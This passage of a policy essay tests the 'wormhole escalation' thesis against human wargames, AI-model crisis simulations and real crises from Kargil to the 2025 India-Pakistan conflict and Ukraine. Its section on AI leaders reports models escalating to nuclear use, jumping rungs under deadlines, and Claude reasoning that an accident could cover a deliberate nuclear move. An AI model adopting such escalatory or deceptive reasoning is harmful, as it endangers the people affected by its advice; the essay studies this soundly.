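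These findings suggest that the United States is less likely to start a war over a lost drone. They have little bearing on Hersman's North Korean example, in which the frightened government is the one that finds a drone overhead. Drones may make that situation more common, because a state that risks no pilot has less reason to stay out of another state's airspace. A ranking by experts has a similar limitation, because it cannot show where two particular governments would disagree.

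### Hacking nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a much larger wargame to study cyber attacks on nuclear command and control. They ran it at eleven locations with 580 players in 115 teams. Some players were students, but more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute over a border region with an equally powerful neighbour.

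The researchers randomly varied what the teams knew about cyber weapons. Some teams had an "exploit", a way into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop it from launching. Others had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbour had the same kind of access to theirs, and the rest had both or neither. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in the region, sends in security forces and announces that it will defend its gains by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it has invaded and is considering a nuclear first strike.

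| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The first scenario comes close to directly testing the narrow version of Hersman's thesis, because it begins in the gray zone with no large conventional war under way. No team launched a nuclear weapon, and most relied on diplomacy and sanctions. A third of the teams put their nuclear forces on alert, which brings a crisis near the strategic level without any conventional war. But these alerts were deliberate responses to the neighbour's open nuclear threat.

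In the second scenario, 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. Fear of being disarmed, the usual explanation for a rush to strike first, had nearly the opposite effect. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second thought the vulnerability led to nuclear restraint. This supports Kroenig's criticism of the "use it or lose it" argument.

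Overconfidence was the greater danger. Schneider and colleagues described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same cautious words, but players trusted the exploit and tended to play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. About 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Forty-three teams planned to attack the neighbour's ability to use its nuclear weapons, and 39 of them included a cyber attack on its command system.

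Many players considered the cyber attack less escalatory because it was covert. A wormhole requires both that belief and a victim who interprets the attack as the start of a nuclear strike. The game had no live opponent to play the victim.

To make up for a vulnerability, some teams gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to automatic systems. One team in the first scenario planned to order its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell the neighbour about the order. If the neighbour disbelieved the warning and hacked the system anyway, the cyber attack would lead straight to a nuclear war that neither government wanted, with no conventional fighting in between. This is the closest that any of the human games came to a wormhole, but it is one team's written plan, and nobody played out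 the consequences.

The exploit was also stronger than a real one is likely to be. Schneider and colleagues deliberately simulated a worst case, and note that such a weapon would probably work only against a highly centralised command system with few backups.

### AI models as national leaders

These human games had no live opponent, so they could not show how a crisis develops as each side responds to the other. AI models can play both sides for many turns. In an early study of this kind, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most of the language models they tested escalated, and did so suddenly and with no reliable pattern.

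Payne, of King's College London, built a more elaborate simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Newer models have since replaced all three.

On each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could differ. They chose at the same time from a list of 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Payne scored the options from −95, for complete surrender, to 1,000, for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80 and the first use of a nuclear weapon against an enemy scored 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Any action at 125 or above, where nuclear signals begin, carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that would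 push it one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The models mostly escalated through intermediate steps, but Payne reports that under a deadline GPT-5.2 and Gemini could jump directly from conventional operations to strategic nuclear war.

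Models reached 1,000 three times, but only once deliberately. In two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower option, 950 in one and 725 in the other, and an accident raised it to 1,000. Gemini chose 1,000 itself, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent first strike. Its stated reason was that the opponent was already stepping up its use of nuclear weapons.

The clearest jump came in a game about the survival of a regime, with a limit of 20 turns. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 chose a conventional assault, at 80 on the escalation ladder. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, at 725, and an accident turned this into all-out nuclear war. The change was sudden and skipped several rungs, but it looks more like a losing player's gamble than a wormhole, because there had been warnings and the decision to use nuclear weapons was intentional. GPT-5.2 had moved nuclear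 weapons forward on turn 17 and announced a nuclear threat on turn 18, which Gemini took to be a bluff. GPT-5.2's stated reason for the strikes was that it was losing territory, the only measure of victory, and had almost run out of time. The escalation to all-out war was accidental, but the crisis was already nuclear by then.

The rules encouraged such gambles. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and in games with a deadline, the side with more territory at the end won. Some of the instructions also encouraged them, including one that read, "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." GPT-5.2 was especially sensitive to deadlines. Its median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a time limit, although the scenarios also differed. Real governments face ultimatums, but they rarely face a final turn after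 which nothing matters.

The accidents are more relevant to Hersman's argument, because one side sees a hostile act that the other did not intend. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. The models could have publicly admitted the accidents, but some tried to exploit the confusion. In one case, Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment, since its opponent did not know the earlier move was a mistake.

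### A calmer result

Six months later, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 responses. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend that a real nuclear-armed state choose no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8 and 23 percent, depending on the model.

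GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's deadline games but almost never recommended them in the benchmark. Adding sentences to the benchmark about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised its combined rate of nuclear threats and use by only about four percentage points. The format probably explains much of the difference, because each benchmark question stood alone and the model had no opponent to out-escalate or losing position to escape.

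For the same reason, the benchmark cannot show whether a model would skip levels as it escalates. It does show that the models' advice is unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11 percent, its answers included both no escalation and a nuclear option. Models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent).

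### From a model's answer to a government's decision

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI is therefore more likely to influence a crisis as an adviser. Neither simulation tested AI in that role, and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

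The human games suggest what checks might exist between a model's advice and a decision. Schneider and colleagues report that one player in the cyber wargame described being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". In the CSIS exercises, policy teams repeatedly pressed the technology teams to explain what each tool would add. The policy teams approved the use of AI to analyse intelligence eight times out of nine, but Hersman and colleagues report that some attached conditions, including testing before the crisis.

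A leader who followed a model's advice to make a nuclear threat would be escalating on purpose. The advice would open a wormhole only if it misled the leader about what the other side was doing, which is close to Johnson's idea of an AI shortcut. An AI system might report that a broken satellite had been attacked, or that a genuine warning was a bluff. Payne found the second kind of mistake in two games, where Gemini discounted GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings immediately before devastating strikes. None of these studies tested whether anyone in a human cabinet would challenge such a mistake.

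## What past and recent crises show

### Technology in the Cold War

Real crises are a harder test of Hersman's thesis than games, and the Cold War provides the longest record of them. *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (Talmadge, 2019) uses three Cold War cases to examine whether technology causes escalation that would not otherwise happen. A new weapon might escalate a war by itself, or leaders might decide to escalate for political reasons and then look for the means. Talmadge found that technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient.

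One of Talmadge's cases was MC 48, the strategy NATO adopted in 1954, which relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. According to the online magazine South Asian Voices, which reviewed her article, the technology needed to carry out the threat was still rudimentary. Policymakers grew more cautious just as improved weapons made the strategy feasible, whereas they should have grown bolder if technology had been the driver. Talmadge allows technology a larger role in inadvertent escalation, particularly when it makes leaders think that striking first will give them an advantage.

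Hersman could accept most of this, since she blames technology only in combination with rivalry and the spread of power. The finding is also of little help in understanding information warfare, because Talmadge studied escalation within wars and MC 48 was a plan that leaders chose openly. Disinformation changes what leaders and the public believe, often before any fighting, so a government might escalate in response to something that never happened. The review in South Asian Voices leaves open how technology affects the move from peace to war, where Hersman's gray-zone route begins.

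One Cold War near miss resembles a wormhole without any of the technology she worries about. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The officers on board had lost reliable contact with their commanders and could not tell whether war had begun. In *Southasia remains the world's likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (Global Southasia, 2026), Sushant Singh recounts that the captain nearly ordered the torpedo's use and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped prevent it.

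The jump to nuclear use would have been sudden and unintended, with no conventional battle before it. But the submarine's crew were already near the top of the escalation ladder before the charges fell, because the superpowers were in an open nuclear crisis and the United States had raised its forces to their second-highest alert level three days earlier.

### Kargil, 1999

A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and seized mountain positions near Kargil. India fought for about two months to recover them. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, Hersman treats the war as a case of small nuclear powers expecting a larger one to rescue them. The paper recounts that President Bill Clinton called both leaders and sent a senior military commander and a senior diplomat to Islamabad. Pakistan's prime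 minister, Nawaz Sharif, insisted on meeting Clinton in person. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, later wrote that the world had been closer to nuclear confrontation than during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Sharif clearly wanted help once the war was going badly, but it is less clear that Pakistan started the war because it expected help. According to South Asian Voices, Pakistan used an old operational plan and had wanted to make Kashmir an international issue since before it had nuclear weapons. Syed Ali Zia Jaffery gives Hersman some support in a CSIS commentary that applies her theory to South Asia. He cites the political scientist Vipin Narang, who found that Pakistan once had a "catalytic" nuclear posture, using the risk of escalation to draw in outsiders, above all the United States. But a state that raises the danger to attract a mediator does so deliberately.

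If Talbott was right, Kargil came near the strategic level, but the danger built up over weeks of infantry, artillery and air combat rather than through a wormhole. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control to limit the war. Pakistan drew the United States in as a mediator, and the Americans used that role to press for a Pakistani withdrawal.

### Pulwama and Balakot, 2019

On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Twelve days later, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a terrorist base at Balakot, in Pakistan. Pakistan responded by sending aircraft across the Line of Control. It shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot.

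India was preparing for an election, and much of the disinformation concerned Indian politics. One story on WhatsApp claimed that a leader of the opposition Congress party had offered the bomber's family a bribe. The governing party had 1.2 million volunteers running its social media campaign, and false stories about the crisis spread quickly among them. Facebook removed hundreds of fake accounts linked to Indian parties and to Pakistan's military. Hersman reports that the campaign still reached more than 2.8 million Facebook users.

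The two sides disagreed even about which aircraft they had lost. India said its MiG pilot had shot down a Pakistani F-16 before his own aircraft was hit. In April two American defence officials told *Foreign Policy* that the United States had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. Indian press reports disputed this the next day, citing radio signatures as proof that an F-16 had gone down.

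Hersman admits that the confusion may have helped to end the crisis, because each government could tell its public that it had won. She suspects that this only delayed the danger, and that each crisis will bring more disinformation than the last. She may be right, but in 2019 the falsehoods seem to have calmed matters at least as much as they inflamed them, and Hersman connects none of them to a military decision. India had also responded with force to an attack on its soldiers at Uri in 2016, which suggests that it did not need a WhatsApp rumour to do so again.

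Technology also did not determine whether India attacked. Prime Minister Narendra Modi complained afterwards that India had lacked Rafale fighters, but, as South Asian Voices observes, India had attacked without them. This fits both Talmadge's finding and Kroenig's view that political aims come first.

It is uncertain how close the crisis came to the strategic level. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, later wrote that an Indian counterpart had told him Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons. Even if the counterpart was right, the crisis had moved from a bombing to an air strike to an air battle over almost two weeks. Leaders chose each military step and skipped no obvious stage.

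### Jaffery's reservations

Jaffery, writing after Balakot, finds Hersman's theory a useful guide to the region. He thinks that inciting sectarian violence in Pakistan through social media could do more harm than an Indian air strike, and would be easier to carry out and harder to deter. He also cites a proposal by the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar that Pakistan redraw its conventional and nuclear thresholds, and suggests that new red lines might include social unrest, an information blackout or a massive cyber attack on important institutions. A government that attached nuclear threats to such red lines would create a direct connection between disinformation and the strategic level, which is part of what is missing from Hersman's gray-zone route. However, any escalation it then chose would be deliberate.

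Jaffery doubts that such a connection existed yet. India and Pakistan had been slow to acquire the most disruptive technologies, so firebreaks still separated the levels of conflict. He argues that from Kargil to Balakot, the fear of crossing a firebreak had restrained both countries and prompted outsiders to intervene. He adds that blurred lines may themselves deter attacks. If neither country can predict how the other would interpret an attack on a dual-use surveillance system, both have a reason to leave such systems alone.

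### Four days in May 2025

India and Pakistan both had new weapons when they fought again in May 2025. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism, two of them in Pakistan's heartland, and avoided military targets. Pakistan responded by shooting down several Indian aircraft. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) finds evidence that India lost up to four.

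The fighting widened every day. According to *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, Pakistan sent drones against Indian bases in 15 places on the night of 7 May. The next day India used drones against Pakistani radars, and Pakistan aimed missiles and drones at 36 locations. Over the following two days India attacked air defences and increasingly sensitive sites, while Pakistan targeted 26 air bases. For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. But Clary finds no evidence that either side sent a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace.

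Two of the places hit had nuclear connections. On 10 May India struck Nur Khan air base, which is in the same wider military district as the Strategic Plans Division, the body that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, although the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. The other was Kirana Hills, an area near Sargodha air base associated with Pakistan's nuclear infrastructure. India's head of air operations denied at the time that India had hit it. Anil Chauhan, chief of defence staff during the conflict, gave a different account in August 2026. He said that a loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target, may have come down there after failing to find a radar, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026).

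The Kirana Hills strike is the best real example of the misunderstanding Hersman fears. A weapon on a conventional mission accidentally landed near a nuclear site during other attacks. Singh argues that Pakistan could have mistaken it for reconnaissance, a warning or the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces, but he offers no evidence that Pakistan did. India was also taking risks deliberately. According to The Week, Chauhan said that India had cleared Sargodha for further strikes even after Pakistan made contact about talks, because India wanted to land the final blow.

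Misinformation circulated throughout the crisis. Indian television channels falsely announced the fall of Islamabad and an attack on Karachi. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan 2026), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper, describes AI-generated content on mainstream outlets in both countries that showed imaginary victories and territorial gains. Chauhan said that Indian forces spent 15 percent of their time countering fake news. Wan thinks the disinformation could easily have drawn the two countries into a longer conflict and perhaps a nuclear one. He gives no example of a commander or minister acting on a fake, and the military exchanges followed from real events.

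According to Clary, there were fewer nuclear signals than in many earlier crises. On 10 May Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said that none had taken place or was planned. The United States, worried by the sharp escalation in fighting the night before, pressed for a ceasefire. India and Pakistan agreed to one that day through the hotline between their military operations chiefs. Singh notes reports of disruptions to that hotline at critical moments.

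Assessments of the nuclear danger in the May 2025 India-Pakistan crisis vary. In 2025 SIPRI warned that strikes on nuclear-related sites and third-party disinformation had "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis", as quoted in ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) stated that India had attacked bases likely to have nuclear roles but that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries. She concluded that both sides had believed they could control escalation and had seen little reason to use nuclear weapons first.

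The conflict moved fast, and it came near the strategic level in one sense, because Indian weapons landed close to parts of Pakistan's nuclear establishment. But it escalated much as Kahn's ladder would suggest, from a terrorist attack to limited strikes, then to drones, missiles and attacks on air bases. Apart from the munition at Kirana Hills, the main steps were intentional. The conflict therefore does not meet two of the three criteria for a wormhole, but it shows how an accident could have changed that result.

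The firebreak between conventional and nuclear war held, which is consistent with Jaffery's central claim. There is less support for his idea that uncertainty would keep both sides away from sensitive systems. India bombed bases that probably had nuclear roles, whereas players in the CSIS exercises had hesitated even to spy on systems that might be nuclear. Hersman's new nuclear paradox, in which conventional war becomes less likely, also fits the region poorly. Militant attacks led to conventional fighting in 2019 and to much heavier fighting in 2025.

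McClafferty's findings point to the older stability-instability paradox instead. Both sides took greater conventional risks because they thought they could control escalation. Singh believes both drew the wrong lesson and came away even more confident. They had not returned to war when he published his article in October 2026, so the main news that year was Chauhan's disclosure about their last war.

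### The war in Ukraine

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a wormhole in this war would have to open between Russia and the nuclear-armed countries that support Ukraine. The war has still included a famous deepfake and several attacks on Russian nuclear-related systems.

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers placed a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. It showed him telling Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. The forgery was crude, and Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that something like it might appear. Zelensky dismissed it the same day in his own video, and Facebook and YouTube removed copies. No unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

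The episode never came near the strategic level. Whoever made the video wanted Ukraine to stop fighting, so if it had worked, it would have reduced the violence, at least at first. Zelensky could also easily refute it by appearing in person. A forged report that an enemy was moving its missiles would be more dangerous, because the enemy would be best placed to disprove it but would have little credibility.

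The attacks on Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 bear more directly on Hersman's argument. On 23 May Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that detects ballistic missiles. A few days later a drone targeted another near Orsk, more than a thousand kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine apparently wanted to make it harder for Russia to track Ukrainian weapons, although outside analysts doubted that these radars were much use for tracking them. American officials told Kyiv they were worried about the strikes. Russia's published policy already listed attacks on sites needed for nuclear retaliation as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons.

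The radar attacks are the closest real counterpart to the satellite example, and the dangerous step did not follow. Some Russian politicians blamed Washington, but Moscow announced no higher nuclear alert. It held exercises with short-range nuclear weapons that month, but had announced them before the attacks. This supports Acton's argument that a government with an innocent explanation available may avoid the worst interpretation. It is a weak test, however, because Ukraine could not have been preparing a nuclear strike of its own. To fear one, Russia would have had to believe that the United States was about to launch it. If American forces had attacked the same radars, Moscow might have interpreted the loss very differently.

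On 1 June 2025 Ukraine went further and attacked the bombers themselves. In an operation called Spider Web, it launched 117 drones from inside Russia at airfields across the country. Ukraine targeted the long-range bombers because they fire cruise missiles at its cities, but they can also carry nuclear weapons. Wan puts the number of nuclear-capable bombers disabled at 10 to 13, a figure from the Russian outlet Pravda.ru. Ukraine claimed to have hit about 40 aircraft of all kinds.

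Russia had changed its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear one. Wan reports that some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but that officials did neither. Russia retaliated with a large conventional missile and drone attack on Ukraine. Ukraine reportedly had not told the United States about the operation in advance, which illustrates how a state without nuclear weapons can create a problem between two that have them.

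Spider Web directly affected Russia's nuclear forces and took Russia by surprise. But it came more than three years into a major conventional war, after long planning, and the crisis did not escalate to a new level afterwards. Wormhole escalation would have required Russia to mistake the raid for part of a Western attempt to disarm it. Nothing Russia did in public suggests it made that mistake.

Russia has also fired the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, at Ukraine with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026, according to SIPRI. Before the first such launch, in November 2024, Russia notified the United States through a channel meant for reducing nuclear risk, which made entanglement less dangerous on that occasion.

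Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that in 2022 American agencies saw a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. That would have been a deliberate choice, which resembles the path to nuclear war that Kroenig describes. Technology may have contributed earlier. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), which uses the war in Ukraine as a case study, argues that emerging technologies gave Russia false confidence in its superiority. If so, technology affected what Russian leaders were willing to attempt and played a larger role than Kroenig allows, though more through overconfidence than through misread warnings.

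### The limits of the record

Very few crises can test the thesis. Clary counts only three cases of serious, deadly fighting between nuclear states: the clashes between the Soviet Union and China in 1969, Kargil, and the 2025 conflict. Two of the three were between India and Pakistan, and none involved the United States, whose early-warning satellites are central to the best-supported part of Hersman's argument. Ukraine's attacks add useful detail, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed them with a nuclear strike.

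Leaders' reasoning is also mostly secret. Outsiders took decades to learn how close the crew of B-59 came to firing their torpedo. More than a year passed before a senior Indian figure acknowledged that a munition might have hit Kirana Hills, and Pakistan has not disclosed how its nuclear planners interpreted the strikes that night. Officials who came through a crisis safely have reasons to describe it as controlled, while politicians and mediators who want credit for ending one have reasons to describe it as nearly catastrophic. McClafferty's interviews are valuable evidence of how experts and former officials saw the 2025 conflict, but they took place after everyone knew how it had ended.

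The absence of nuclear war does not rule out a rare, sudden jump either. Suppose that each serious clash between nuclear powers carried an independent one-in-ten chance of such a jump. Three clashes in a row would still pass without one 73 percent of the time. Bunn similarly warns that even an annual risk of one in a thousand adds up over the long term. Over a century, it comes to almost 10 percent. These calculations show only that such a risk could have gone unnoticed, not that it exists, because the record would also be peaceful if the risk were zero.
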